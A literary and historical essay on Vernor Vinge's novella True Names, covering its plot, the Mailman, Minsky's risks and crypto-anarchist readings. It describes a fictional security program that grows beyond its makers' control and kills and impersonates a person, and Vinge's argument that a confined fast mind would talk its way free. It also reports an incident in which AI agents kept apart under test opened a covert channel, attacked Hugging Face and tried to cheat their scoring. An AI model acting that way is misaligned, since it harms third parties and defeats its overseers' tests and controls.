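# True Names by Vernor Vinge: the Mailman, secret identities and godlike power on a network

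## The novella, its world and its plot

*True Names* (1981) is a science fiction novella of about 30,000 words by Vernor Vinge. Its main characters are computer hackers who call themselves warlocks and meet in a shared imaginary landscape, the Other Plane. They hide their legal identities, or True Names, from the government and from one another. The plot is a hunt for the Mailman, an unknown figure who is quietly taking over the computers that run the United States, and who needs hours or days to answer any message. According to the University of Houston's *Vernor Vinge Sees our Future*, home computers were a novelty when the story came out, and the internet consisted of a couple of hundred host machines. Very few writers had yet imagined a network as a place where people might spend part of their lives.

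### Writing and publication

Vinge (1944–2024) earned a doctorate in mathematics at the University of California, San Diego, and taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University for thirty years. He had published fiction in magazines since 1965, but *True Names* was the first of his tales to firmly establish his reputation, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Vinge, Vernor*. He later wrote the novels *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) and *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), and a 1993 paper on the "technological singularity", his term for the point when machines more intelligent than people make the future unknowable.

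The idea for the novella came from a real conversation, which Vinge described to the magazine editor Kevin Kelly (2010) in *Singular Visionary*, an interview from fourteen years after the story appeared. In 1978 or 1979 his university had a small PDP-11/44 computer with a few dial-in lines, and Vinge had bought a very expensive display and a 300-baud modem to work from home. One day a stranger on the same machine started a conversation with him through a program named Talk. Abbate's *True Risks?* quotes a fuller account that Vinge wrote in 2001. The stranger gave an implausible name, Vinge gave another, and each tried to work out who the other really was. Vinge gave up first, saying he had to go because he was actually a personality simulator and his artificial nature would become obvious if he kept talking. Afterwards he realized that he had just lived a science fiction story.

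That exchange already introduces much of the novella, including the false names, the guessing game, and the idea of a program that can pass for a person if nobody talks to it for too long.

At the end of the text, Vinge gave its dates as June 1979 to January 1980. It was the first story he wrote on a word processor, according to SFcrowsnest's *True Names And The Opening Of The Cyberscience Frontier by Vernor Vinge*. Dell published it in 1981 in *Binary Star #5*, a double volume with George R. R. Martin's *Nightflyers*. Bluejay Books reissued it alone in November 1984, with illustrations by Bob Walters and an afterword by Marvin Minsky, the director of the artificial intelligence laboratory at MIT. (Abbate dates the afterword to 1983, but the Bluejay copyright date is 1984.) Baen made it the title story of a collection in 1987. In 2001 Tor printed it with about ten essays, several by computer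 scientists it had influenced, as *True Names and the Opening of the Cyberspace Frontier*, and Penguin published an expanded version in 2016. Despite the earlier reprints, Kirkus Reviews' *True Names*, a review of the Tor book, called the novella hard to find, probably in part because it is too long for most anthologies and too short to fill a book.

### The Other Plane and the world around it

Vinge never says what year the story is set in, but he mentions that the ARPA network, the internet's ancestor, is more than half a century old, which suggests about 2020 or a little later.

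To reach the Other Plane, a warlock uses a Portal, a device that reads and feeds brain signals through five suction electrodes on the scalp. The signals are faint and ambiguous, so the user first has to drift into something like self-hypnosis, which the hero does by staring at the trees outside his window and listening to the wind. A typical Portal link runs at about 50,000 baud, some 170 times the rate of the modem Vinge had at home but far less than a flat video picture would take. This is enough because the link carries only cues. The user's imagination supplies the swamp, the cold and the damp seeping through his boots, much as a reader builds a whole scene from a few dozen words. But if his interpretation stops fitting the cues, he drops out of the Other Plane. The low data rate also matters to the plot, because the government could easily spot anyone who used a wide channel.

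Everything a warlock sees on the network corresponds to something computers are doing. A row of stepping stones through a swamp is a chain of links from one network to the next, and a false step breaks the connection. Forests and marshes stand for the ground networks and the low satellites. A big communications satellite in high orbit is a ledge near the top of a mountain, and the largest government and company databases shine as a pearly light in the water. The Coven, a group of leading warlocks, meets in a castle whose walls and moat are real barriers within a program. A fire creature named Alan lives in the lava-filled moat and tests every visitor. He wears an asbestos Alan Turing T-shirt. Turing was the mathematician who proposed judging a machine by whether it can pass for human in conversation. Alan is a personality simulator, a program that imitates a person without being self-aware.

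The warlocks disagree about why their network takes the form of a magical world. Erythrina and the Slimey Limey argue that the mind handles spells and castles more easily than files and communications protocols. Mr. Slippery, the hero, grants that they have a point but suspects the reason is that such a world is a lot of fun to live in. Minsky, in his afterword to Vinge's novella, favors the argument from convenience. He argues that an icon has to show how a thing can be used but not how it works, and he thinks human consciousness steers the rest of the brain with similarly little understanding of its workings. Vinge's plot gives the argument some support. His civil servants won't indulge in fantasy and lag behind the warlocks, while the military has secretly built a drab version of the same system and puts up a much better fight.

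In the everyday world, ninety-eight percent of jobs involve a "data set", roughly an office terminal. Operating one requires a licence, so an official who withdraws it can put a person out of work for good, leaving them only welfare and a small flat in a city tower. Portals to the Other Plane are getting cheaper, amateurs wander its swamps in growing numbers, and newspapers explain the technology to the public. The text thus draws the line less strictly than Abbate, who writes that anyone with enough computing power to enter is by definition an outlaw. The warlocks, whom the government calls "vandals", are criminals because of what they do in the Other Plane, which runs from pranks on officials to tax fraud on a national scale.

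For thirty years that government has relied on automated central planning. Officials have gradually replaced legal texts with programs that work directly on the databases to allocate resources, suggest legislation and outline military strategy. Anyone who alters one of these decision programs in effect alters the law, and may do so unnoticed. Investigators found out about the Mailman only because a few departments of the Federal Screw Standards Commission still kept their main records on paper, and the paper no longer matched the computers. About thirty percent of the decision programs they could check this way showed tampering, and they have no way to check the rest.

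### The plot

Roger Pollack lives in northern California and writes participation novels, a kind of interactive fiction. On the Other Plane he is Mr. Slippery, a member of the Coven. One spring morning, agents of the Department of Welfare come to his house, having learned his True Name. Their leader, Virginia, is after the Mailman, and she gives Roger a choice between ruin and spying on his friends.

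At the Coven's castle the Mailman appears only as a teleprinter in a corner, which answers typed questions an hour or a week later. Two warlocks, DON.MAC and Wiley J. Bastard, have already joined him in the hope of real political power. Erythrina, one of the ablest members, takes Mr. Slippery aside. She believes that the Mailman has killed DON.MAC and put a simulator in his place. She also thinks the Mailman's replies are slow because he is far away, probably in the asteroid belt, scouting for an alien invasion. Mr. Slippery doubts that aliens are involved but agrees to help.

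Virginia's superiors look into what the pair have found, become alarmed, and give them access to the federal computers. The pair find signs of tampering there, but no aliens. To follow these signs, they seize more and more of the world's processors, including the military's, until their own minds are running partly on the machines. DON.MAC attacks them there. During the battle, which stops communications all over the world, Erythrina loses her connection and has to tell Mr. Slippery her True Name so that he can reconnect her. Together they erase DON.MAC, who was a simulator after all. They briefly control virtually every connected computer on Earth and in orbit, then give up that power.

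Ten weeks later the world is in an economic depression. Pollack repairs government systems under Virginia's supervision, and she has forbidden him to meet Erythrina on the Other Plane. The Slimey Limey warns him that something like the Mailman is still alive, and that its style reminds the Limey of Erythrina. So Pollack flies across the country to find Erythrina, whose legal name is Debby Charteris. He stops at a railway terminal in Boston to pick up a pistol he secretly ordered by mail, then goes to her tower block in Providence, Rhode Island. Three teenage building guards take the gun from him on the stairs. Charteris turns out to be a frail old woman who began as a keypunch operator, and who has had one stroke and expects another.

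She has worked out that the Mailman was a security program that a team at the National Security Agency abandoned about ten years earlier. A forgotten copy grew in the network until it became self-aware, though it needed hours of computing for a few seconds of thought. The presence that the Limey noticed is Erythrina herself. She has adapted the program's kernel, the small core from which it grew, and is moving her personality into it before her body dies.

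Pollack could probably still stop her. He decides not to.

Summaries of the book often get this ending wrong. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, for instance, describes the villain as a "possibly paranormal (or demented) colleague" of the hackers, which would fit some of the characters' early guesses but not the solution.

### Between Brunner and Gibson

Abbate, a historian of computing, finds only one comparable work before *True Names*, John Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* (1975). It also sets a gifted hacker against federal agents. In Brunner's future, every person has a computer code that determines their standing in society, and an expert can invent new identities or release a "tapeworm", a program that rewrites somebody's credit rating or criminal record. The computer security term "worm" comes from Brunner. But his hero uses the network only to change events outside it, and nobody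 in the book has a life or a persona online.

William Gibson's *Neuromancer*, published in 1984, three years after *True Names*, popularized the word "cyberspace" and made hacking glamorous. According to Abbate, Vinge had an expert's understanding of computers and Gibson did not, and Gibson's cyberspace is mainly a place for business and crime. Vinge's warlocks also steal, but they spend just as much time gossiping, showing off and flirting. Abbate also notes that women in early cyberpunk rarely share the men's computer skills, whereas the most powerful hacker in *True Names* is an elderly woman.

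Vinge was early and original, but it is harder to say whether he started the cyberpunk movement. Publishers Weekly's piece on *True Names* credits him with the story "that began SF's cyberpunk revolution". Strange Horizons, in a review of his later novel *Rainbows End*, says more cautiously that many cite the novella as cyberpunk's true precursor. The cautious wording is better, because Gibson's own "Johnny Mnemonic" also dates from 1981, and the publication of *True Names* a few years before *Neuromancer* doesn't show that Gibson took anything from Vinge.

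The novella's influence on programmers is much easier to document. The designers of Habitat, an online game and community that Lucasfilm Games created in 1985, named *True Names* as an inspiration and put Vinge's face on the game's money.

### Awards and verdicts

*True Names* was a finalist for the field's two main prizes, the Hugo and the Nebula, in the best novella category (The Hugo Awards, *1982 Hugo Awards*; SFWA, *Nebula Awards Nominees and Winners*). It lost both to Poul Anderson's "The Saturn Game", a story about space explorers who lose themselves in a role-playing game. In *Hugo Nominees*, the novelist Jo Walton (2011) could hardly believe the Hugo result. She called Anderson's novella "okay", but Vinge's and a rival novella by John Varley "classics". The critic Rich Horton replied under her article that the significance of *True Names* had not been as clear at the time.

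It was clearer to people who worked with computers. Kirkus Reviews describes an immediate reaction among AI researchers and hackers. According to the entry *True Names ... and Other Dangers* in the Jargon File, a hackers' dictionary, Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, used to say the story "expresses the spirit of hacking best".

The Libertarian Futurist Society (2007), which honours fiction about liberty and the abuse of state power, eventually put *True Names* in its Prometheus Hall of Fame. The novella tied with *It Can't Happen Here*, Sinclair Lewis's novel about a dictatorship in America. The society praised Vinge for giving the public a first glimpse of cyberspace and for showing how the struggle for control might spread there.

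Later critics mostly admire the ideas but have some reservations about the storytelling. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls the story "intermittently tangled" but its vision of cyberspace "prescient". The complaint is fair, since Vinge presents an alien invader and then DON.MAC as the culprit before revealing the real one, and leaves the explanation to a long conversation after the action is over. SciFi Mind's *True Names by Vernor Vinge*, a rereading prompted by the author's death, finds the book "not strong on character", which is hard to dispute for most of its length, though the same reviewer found the meeting in Providence very moving. The Quill to Live's *True Names* (2024) praises a "stunningly accurate image of the future". That goes too far, because, as Abbate points out, the early novels about cyberspace have no children, no online shops and hardly any email. Vinge expected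 the inhabitants to be adult experts, which may be why he anticipated pseudonyms and security so much better than what everybody else would do with a network.

Some readers take the plot as a warning about a program left to grow, which nearly takes over the world because its makers lost track of a copy. Privacy campaigners read it as a defence of secret identities online, since a warlock is safe from the state only while his True Name stays hidden. Others see it mainly as a story about people who gain godlike power by joining their minds to the world's computers and must then decide what to do with it.

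## A warning about a program left to grow

Readers who take *True Names* as a warning start from its solution, that the enemy is a government program nobody remembered to switch off. Vinge gives the main clue early, in the Mailman's slow replies. The characters try several explanations before Erythrina finds the right one, and the text has enough detail for readers to test them all.

### The clue of the slow replies

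| Who the Mailman might be | Delay to expect | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| A clown on a cheap machine | Long, because everything he does is slow | Its programs act faster than Erythrina can |
| A federal agent at an office terminal | Minutes | Replies take hours or days |
| Someone in orbit | Under three seconds | Replies take hours or days |
| Aliens in the asteroid belt | Up to about an hour, changing as the planets move | Nobody finds a signal from there |
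| A mind that computes slowly | Hours or days, depending on how much thought a reply needs | Nobody believes that a program can be a person |

The Coven long took the Mailman for a clown with poor equipment, until it began pulling off stunts that impressed them. Virginia suggests that Pollack tell his friends the Mailman is a federal agent, since somebody working from an ordinary terminal would also seem slow to a warlock. She doesn't know that the government did make the Mailman. Mr. Slippery then considers whether the Mailman could be one of the six hundred or so people who live in space. But the signal delay would be too short to explain its slowness, at about an eighth of a second from the high communications satellites and little more than a second from L5, which is as far away as the Moon.

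Erythrina's alien theory is better. She notices that the Mailman's programs are very quick and that only the part that holds a conversation is slow, taking at least an hour to reply. A one-hour round trip at the speed of light puts the speaker 30 light-minutes away, or about 3.6 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. An object in the middle of the asteroid belt is that far from us only when it is on the far side of the Sun, and at its nearest it is less than half as far. Replies from there should therefore take between about 28 and 62 minutes, in a cycle of some fifteen months. Erythrina sees no such cycle, and supposes that the Mailman adds extra delay to hide it. This extra assumption keeps her theory consistent, but the theory still explains the hour much better than the week.

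She can test the theory. Aliens would need a radio link, and she expects them to hide it among the data from NASA's space probes. She and Mr. Slippery sift five years of transmissions in three minutes. They find plenty of irregular sources, but none that moves like an object in orbit.

In all their early guesses, the characters assume that the Mailman thinks at human speed, so they blame the delay on its equipment, typing or distance. Erythrina finally drops this assumption and realizes that the Mailman was on Earth all along and was slow because of its thinking. This explains the week-long delay as well as the hour-long one, since a harder question takes more computing. It also explains the enormous amount of processing that the two warlocks had traced to Earth or low orbit.

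The program could not answer quickly, although summaries of the novella often say that it answered slowly to hide that it wasn't human. Pollack suggests the same in the last scene, and Erythrina corrects him. She had argued from the start that the delay was too great a handicap to be a red herring. The teleprinter, however, may well be a disguise, since nobody expects quick answers from one.

In Vinge's novella, Erythrina estimates that the Mailman's programs had run for several years but that it had only fifteen or twenty hours of human-like self-awareness. If "several" means three, the Mailman averaged about 2.4 seconds of thought per hour of computing, or about seven minutes per week, though it presumably sped up as it took over more machines. After a week's delay, its replies could run to several thousand words, far more than a person could say in seven minutes, so ordinary programs probably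 did much of the writing. When DON.MAC, who is defending the Mailman, pauses the battle to bargain, he mentions the dangers of the last thousand seconds. At the average rate, the Mailman had thought for less than one second in that time.

### Where the Mailman came from

The team at the National Security Agency (NSA) wanted to automate the protection of computer systems. Their kernel was neither very effective nor aware by itself, but they designed it to live inside large systems and gradually gain power and awareness, regardless of its operators' policies or mistakes. This independence makes sense for a guard, because a careless operator can let an intruder in, but it also makes the guard very hard for its operators to correct.

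The managers cancelled the project. They had noticed the resemblance to Frankenstein, or at least a threat to their own power, and the program was in any case slow and expensive and needed a lot of storage. Erythrina finds it easy to believe that somebody left a copy behind, because a weapons project she worked on lost track of thousands of megabytes in its own databases. The copy grew partly because its designers had built it to grow, and partly because the networks around it became more powerful. For years the Mailman was held back by scarce computing power, as Abbate points out, and not by anyone's vigilance.

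The program has been changing the government from inside for at least a year before investigators notice anything. They find tampering in thirty percent of the decision programs they can check, which frightens them partly because those changes alone would take a large team of technicians and lawyers months to make. Later the warlocks find diverted resources, and officials whose promotions and transfers don't quite follow the rules. Each change is too small for an ordinary employee to notice. Together with larger distortions elsewhere, these changes point to a single hidden interest that controls Venezuela, large parts of Alaska and most of the economic base of the low satellite network.

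The Mailman also kills. DON.MAC was the first warlock to join it, and he made an ideal victim because he had always pretended to be half machine. His figure never left the Other Plane, and a simulator stood in for him at least part of the time. After he died, the simulator kept running. Mr. Slippery had noticed only a silly fixed smile and a slightly repetitive way of promoting the Mailman. Erythrina had watched DON.MAC both directly and with programs for two thousand hours, or about twelve weeks, and never found a living person controlling the figure.

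Even so, when DON.MAC appears in the battle with vastly greater powers, Mr. Slippery takes him for a living man, and for the Mailman himself. Erythrina needs further analysis to conclude that there is still no person behind DON.MAC. A certain lack of imagination and a smirk at the wrong moment give him away.

### Minsky's three risks

In his afterword, Minsky hopes and expects that people will stop writing step-by-step instructions for computers. Instead, they will express what they want, and programs that understand intentions will write the code. He sees three risks in this.

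The first is self-deception. People like to think they know what they want and merely can't express it clearly. Minsky thinks this assumes a self somewhere in the mind with unmixed wishes, and he doubts anybody has one.

The second comes from leaving the choice of means to a servant, whether human or machine. The more methods the servant may use, the more can go wrong, and the master may learn too late that the servant has misread the goal. Minsky cites old tales such as Faust and the Sorcerer's Apprentice as examples.

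His "ultimate risk" is that people will build goal-seeking programs that make themselves more and more powerful. People will want the power, and they will also want to be spared the work of deciding what they want. Anyone given three wishes by a genie, he suggests, would first ask to be told what they wanted most. With programs that powerful, the slightest careless design accident could lead the machines to put their own goals ahead of ours.

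Minsky's *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"* (1984), a separate version of the essay, reverses the order of the first two risks. The printed order is more logical, since even a perfect servant can't carry out a wish its master hasn't decided on. All three risks fit the NSA project. The team wanted to protect computer systems but apparently never decided against whom. It left the method to the kernel, which it built to grow.

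Minsky is less reliable on the Mailman itself. He puts it last in a list of dangerous machines from fiction. The robots in Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* try to protect people from themselves, and the computer in *Colossus* tries to protect them from an enemy they don't suspect, while the Mailman, in his view, has "motives of its very own". But Erythrina, who has studied its remains and traced the original project, says it "was only doing what he had been designed to do". It was taking over the System, the characters' name for the whole network, to protect it from everyone, including its owners.

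Minsky's view has some merit. Erythrina is the only character who has examined the evidence, and her account explains the Mailman's choice of victims, since hackers are exactly the people a security program is supposed to keep out. Even the planned conquest of the government makes sense for a guard that counts the system's operators as threats. There are reasons for doubt, since the Mailman taunts Mr. Slippery in a message that ends with the word "sucker", and one of the federal investigators thinks it has an ideology. Erythrina also isn't a neutral witness, because she has plans of her own for the kernel. Still, her account places the Mailman with the well-meaning machines on Minsky's list, and this makes the warning more troubling, because a program can do enormous harm without rebelling if its makers define its job badly.

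The Mailman can put on a human disguise quickly, but it can't quickly think of what to say. His explanation of the teleprinter, that the Mailman types its messages because it can't spare the time for a disguise, is therefore also right only about the shortage of time. When the teleprinter first arrived at the castle, it came in what looked like a removal van, with a driver and a loader who answered all of Alan's questions correctly, and both were simulators. DON.MAC's face and voice worked in real time too.

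Another objection is that the story pokes fun at its own answer, so it can't be a serious warning. Erythrina introduces it as "the greatest cliche of the Computer Age", and by 1981 the computer that turns on its makers was a stock figure of films and novels. The best reply is that the NSA's managers knew the cliché too. They recognized the Frankenstein story and cancelled the project, but somebody overlooked a copy. The danger in Vinge's story comes from carelessness, which is probably more common than a mad scientist's pride. The objection is stronger against the view that the warning is the book's main point, because Vinge covers the Mailman's origin in part of one conversation and then moves on to what Erythrina has done with its kernel.

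### Slow minds and fast ones

Twelve years after *True Names*, Vinge's essay on the technological singularity, *The Singularity* (1993), mentions a being like the Mailman only in a parenthesis, with a note citing the novella. Vinge calls it a "far-fetched possibility" that people could build a mind equal to their own on hardware weaker than a brain, by accepting that it would be "literally slow". He thinks it much more likely that developing the software would take many false starts, so that computers would be substantially more powerful than brains before any became self-aware.

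In his 1993 essay, Vinge worries mainly about a mind much faster than its makers. He asks the reader to imagine being locked up by masters who think a million times more slowly. One week for them would be about 19,000 years for the prisoner, who would surely think of "helpful advice" that incidentally set him free. Vinge concludes that confinement can't work. The Mailman, by contrast, thinks about 1,500 times more slowly than the people around it. It has to leave everything urgent to programs without imagination, and two more imaginative people defeat it. If Vinge's argument about faster minds is right, that defeat offers little reassurance.

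In the essay, Vinge keeps one idea from the novella, that the first machine to wake up may surprise even the researchers working on it.

### Can a program pass for a person?

The plot depends on the assumption that no program can pass for a human in real time. Mr. Slippery defines passing as fooling a real person "for any extended time", and Erythrina says no simulator has ever fooled her for more than a few minutes.

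The assumption is out of date for short conversations. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a Turing test in which each judge exchanged messages with a person and a program for five minutes, then said which was which. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Jones and Bergen told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular human character, judges picked it as the human in 73 percent of games. In *AI can seem more human than real humans*, a UC San Diego news article about the study, Jones says people should be much less confident that a stranger they meet online is human.

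Five minutes is hardly an extended time. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, let judges take as long as they liked, and games lasted from 30 to 100 minutes. The researchers expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because the test was in Finnish, which has relatively little training data. Of the 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 got it wrong and 3 were undecided. This result is impressive, though less so than the length of the games suggests, because judges asked only about five questions each. They also saw both answers at the same moment, so they couldn't identify the program by its speed.

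It is unclear whether longer conversations help the judge. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), which used group discussions, found that people did better with moderately long ones than with very short ones. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) reused 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's study and found no simple relation between length and accuracy. The human judges had been right about 55 percent of the time, while GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns in text, was right 89 percent of the time. So Erythrina was wise to have programs watch DON.MAC too. But GPTZero was right only 59 percent of the time against ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, because ELIZA doesn't write like a modern language model. A detector might have similar trouble with something as unusual as the Mailman's simulators.

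DON.MAC had to pass for a particular man among people who knew him, which is harder than seeming human. *Identity from the Outside*, a 2026 paper on "personality clones", stresses that the usual tests with strangers don't measure this. Wellyanto and colleagues tested it directly by building a program from ten years of one author's private messages and letting his friends and colleagues question it for up to ten minutes. When the program competed against a friend imitating the author, the judges chose the program in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed against the author himself, they chose him in 13 of 20. With so few rounds, neither result differs reliably from chance, and the rules discouraged the personal questions that would have settled the matter. DON.MAC's twelve weeks among old acquaintances were a far longer test.

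However, even the short tests undermine the reasoning behind the plot. Vinge made the Mailman slow because he assumed that only a real mind could converse convincingly, and that a real mind would need more computing than the network could supply in real time. Language models answer at once, whether or not they have minds. If the Mailman had been able to use one, it could have replied without the delay that Erythrina had to explain.

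### Could a program spread unnoticed?

The other assumption is that software can spread through a network without its makers noticing. The closest recent parallel is an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents that it meant to keep apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through shared software, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. In a summary of the same investigation, Greenblatt (2026) adds that agents had used such message boards in training since May, but that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Like the Mailman, the agents exploited a gap in a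 large system and pursued a narrow task by means that nobody had approved. But the Mailman was a single program that grew for years and sought control of the whole network, whereas these were many separate agents that wanted a passing score and did most of this within a week. OpenAI had also started them itself and had transcripts to show the investigators, while the NSA didn't know that its program was running.

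## A defence of secret identities online

Vinge opens *True Names* with the old fairy-tale rule that an enemy who learns a sorcerer's true name can destroy or enslave him with ordinary spells. He adds that computers have people worrying about true names again. Some privacy campaigners took this as a serious political idea. They had plenty to draw on, because much of the plot depends on who knows whose name.

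### How a True Name gives power

In Vinge's novella, the government finds Roger Pollack by guessing what sort of person a great warlock would be. The Department of Welfare spent three months trying and failing to identify somebody of his calibre. Its investigators then began watching artists and novelists, reasoning that some of them must be drawn to vandalism and would be good at it. Pollack wrote the best participation novels in the world, so he was one of the first people they looked at. After that they only had to wait for evidence. He blames his own greed, because he thinks a successful warlock can't safely be successful in the real world too.

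Once Virginia has Roger Pollack's name, no disguise works against her. She monitors his home computer and follows him through the Other Plane, where she appears as a frog while he is disguised as a dog. She can also send him to prison or take away his licence to work. During the battle, the government sends helicopter gunships to his address.

Erythrina has had similar power over Wiley J. Bastard, a timid life-insurance salesman from Peoria, for almost six months. She uses his real name to read everything he sends and everything the Mailman tells him, though he thinks the worst she can do is give it to the police.

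The Slimey Limey keeps his name secret. He has taken about three billion dollars from a criminal network's banks and spread it over three million ordinary accounts, one of them his own, at roughly a thousand dollars each. Mr. Slippery bets that he could come close to finding the Limey from that alone, but he has failed before. He once suspected that the Limey's unusually plain face was his real one, and spent months devising a search for it in American and European photo files.

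Erythrina reveals her name to save her life. DON.MAC has traced her to a suburb of Providence with about 100,000 flats and cut off the suburb's power and communications. She can see a military communications tower from her window. Mr. Slippery could aim the tower's narrow beam at her roof, but only if he knows which building is hers. She hesitates, then tells him her name and address, even though the government already controls him and is bound to learn them too.

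The best evidence for the privacy reading comes after the battle, when Virginia demands the True Names of the other warlocks. Pollack refuses, although she reminds him that some of her colleagues would like him dead. She gives way because her superiors need him in case something like the Mailman comes back. But Vinge also shows a drawback of secrecy. Mr. Slippery has known Erythrina for a year and wishes that warlocks could trade True Names as openly as phone numbers.

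### Can enough computing power unmask anyone?

One of the agents tells Pollack that the government can catch any single vandal if it concentrates all its resources. Pollack has read enough secret memos to know that officials believe this, but he thinks it is very far from true. Events in the story mostly support his view. Finding Pollack took a good guess, and DON.MAC, even with a large share of the world's computers, can trace Erythrina only to her suburb.

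The usefulness of computing power in finding someone depends on what is hiding them. The Limey hides in a crowd, and an investigator can shrink a crowd by comparing it with another that includes him. Suppose there are a billion bank accounts in America and Europe, and after each theft the Limey pays three million of them at random, always including his own. Any two lists would share about 9,000 accounts by chance, and any three would share about 27. After the fourth theft, his would probably be the only account on all four lists. He could avoid this by paying the same three million people each time, but an investigator could still compare that list with anything else known about him, such as his dated British accent.

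None of this takes much computing. The hard part is getting the lists. The government has more of them than anyone, so the warlocks write huge programs to search its personnel records for one another's quirks.

Encryption gives much better protection against raw computing power. Each bit added to a key doubles the work of trying every possible key. A 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion possible values, and a large group of computers can try them all. A 128-bit key would take nearly five thousand billion billion times as much work, so even someone who controlled every computer on Earth would need a mathematical shortcut or a careless user.

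### The quarrel over encryption

Mr. Slippery doesn't trust the government's standard encryption. He prefers schemes that "leaked out of academia" despite the "petulant objections" of the National Security Agency. Vinge was alluding to a real dispute that was at its height when he wrote the story.

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key, and for that they needed a channel that was already secure. Rid (2016) gives the standard example. Alice posts the key to Bob, but Eve copies the letter on its way and can read everything they send afterwards. Public-key encryption solved this by giving each person two linked keys. Bob publishes one, which anyone can use to lock a message that only his private key will unlock. Strangers could now communicate securely without meeting or trusting a go-between.

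The American government wanted to restrict strong encryption, citing national security. Computer scientists in universities and industry wanted businesses and ordinary citizens to have it. According to Abbate, strong encryption had been on a list of "munitions" under export control since 1976. That year the National Bureau of Standards adopted the Data Encryption Standard, which came out of research at IBM. Its key was only 56 bits long, which later became the upper limit for exports. In 1997 researchers broke the standard by trying keys until one worked.

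In the story, the academic schemes have leaked out over "the last fifteen years", which would put the quarrel in the early twenty-first century. Vinge evidently expected it to last a long time. The quarrel continued through the 1990s, but strong encryption is now widely and legally available.

In the novella, encryption offers less protection to somebody the police have already found. Mr. Slippery's encryption routines appear to be in perfect order when he checks them before setting out for the Coven, but they protect messages between machines, and Virginia is watching his machine.

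### Timothy May and crypto anarchy

Timothy May, a physicist who had worked at Intel, did more than anyone to turn the novella into a political programme. In *"True Names," chat with Vinge, and Cypherpunks*, May (1994) recalls discovering it in 1986 as a circulating photocopy. He thought it fitted with the work of the cryptographer David Chaum. In his essay *Crypto Anarchy and Virtual Communities*, May credits Chaum with the key ideas, including untraceable email and digital money that doesn't reveal who spent it. He adds that Chaum may not share his political conclusions.

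Chaum's digital money relies on what he called a blind signature. A customer makes up a random serial number for a coin and disguises it with a secret factor. The bank signs the disguised number and takes the coin's value from the customer's account. The customer then removes the factor, which leaves a valid signature on the original number. When a shop deposits the coin, the bank can check its own signature and make sure nobody has spent the coin before, but it can't tell which customer the coin came from. The Limey's three million decoys provided a weaker version of the same protection.

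In 1988 May put these ideas together in a short text, which he handed out at a cryptography conference and a hackers' conference. Four years later he read it at the founding meeting of the cypherpunks, a group that promoted privacy through cryptography. In *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*, May (1992) predicts that two people will be able to do business without ever knowing "the True Name, or legal identity, of the other". He expects this anonymity to transform taxation and regulation. He admits that criminals will use it, and that it will even make possible "abhorrent markets for assassinations and extortion". But he doesn't think these dangers will stop it, any more than the medieval guilds could stop the effects of printing.

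May took from Vinge the term, the hostile government and the idea of a society whose members know each other only by false names. His main change was to make hiding much easier. Vinge's warlocks stay hidden through skill and constant effort, and most of them are trying to unmask the others, but May expected software to give everyone nearly perfect protection.

Strangers need some reason to keep their promises to each other, and May's answer was reputation. He thought it would matter far more than credit ratings did in his day. For this to work, a pseudonym has to last and nobody else must be able to use it. The technology blog Freedom to Tinker explains that cryptography can provide both without any check on who the person really is. The owner of a private key signs each message with it, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the same owner signed them all. People who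 have spent years building a reputation under one pseudonym could lose it if they cheat.

The weak point is that a cheat can drop one name and start again with another. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, find that much cooperation can survive this if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established members. The Coven's version of this custom is harsher. Alan questions visitors about what they have done in the castle before, and petitioners who fail his tests may lose much of their stored data.

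Vinge saw another weakness in reputation. It belongs to a name, and somebody else may take over that name, as the Mailman took over DON.MAC's. A cryptographic signature would not have helped if the Mailman had also stolen the key.

The cypherpunks' mailing list began in 1992, and its members developed or promoted tools such as anonymous remailers, which strip the sender's address from an email before passing it on. They encouraged new members to read *True Names*. In the *Cyphernomicon*, his long guide to the movement's ideas, May lists the novella first among the motivations for crypto anarchy, ahead of Ayn Rand.

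### Leonard Foner's warning

Leonard Foner, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, drew a darker lesson from the same story. In a 1995 essay that Abbate quotes, he described its world as "a panopticon of unimaginable proportions", after the prison design that lets a guard watch every inmate. He thought such a world would come about if the public had no access to strong cryptography. He noted that some people compared private conversation to the right to bear arms, as a last defence against oppression. But he disagreed with May about where the problem lay, and thought the important questions were political ones about who may use encryption and who may break it.

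Foner is right about the government's ambitions, but he exaggerates when he says that normal people in the story have no privacy. Vinge writes that "most folks, honest citizens or warlocks" distrust the official encryption. One agent suspects that tens of thousands of people with simple equipment get away with tax and welfare fraud because they steal so little. Even on an old office terminal, Pollack can read his messages in private by copying the whole public bulletin board and searching it at home, so that nobody can tell which entries he wanted. Some of the worst snooping comes from warlocks. Wiley and Robin Hood have devised ways to decrypt thousands of phone messages as people send them and pick out key phrases.

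### Who benefits from secrecy?

Abbate thinks May misread the novella's politics. May described his project as a cryptographic version of *True Names* with "anarcho-capitalist features", meaning a stateless society in which people make whatever bargains they like. Such a society would depend on private property, but Vinge's heroes have little respect for it. Abbate calls their world a technocracy, because power there comes from owning hardware and knowing how to program it. She sees a technocratic tendency in May too. He wrote that he had "very little faith in democracy" and welcomed crypto anarchy because it would free people's dealings from the control of "the mob".

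The text supports her. Robin Hood cut the government's tax revenue by three percent in a year, and nobody voted for that or agreed to it in a contract. Within the Coven, a member who discovers another's name can enslave him, as Erythrina did with Wiley. May could reply that he wanted to remove this inequality by giving everybody the warlocks' protection. That is a fair defence of his programme, but it makes the Coven a poor model for it. His forecast has also done badly so far. As Abbate points out, strong encryption has not led most people to reject the law or stopped governments from enforcing it.

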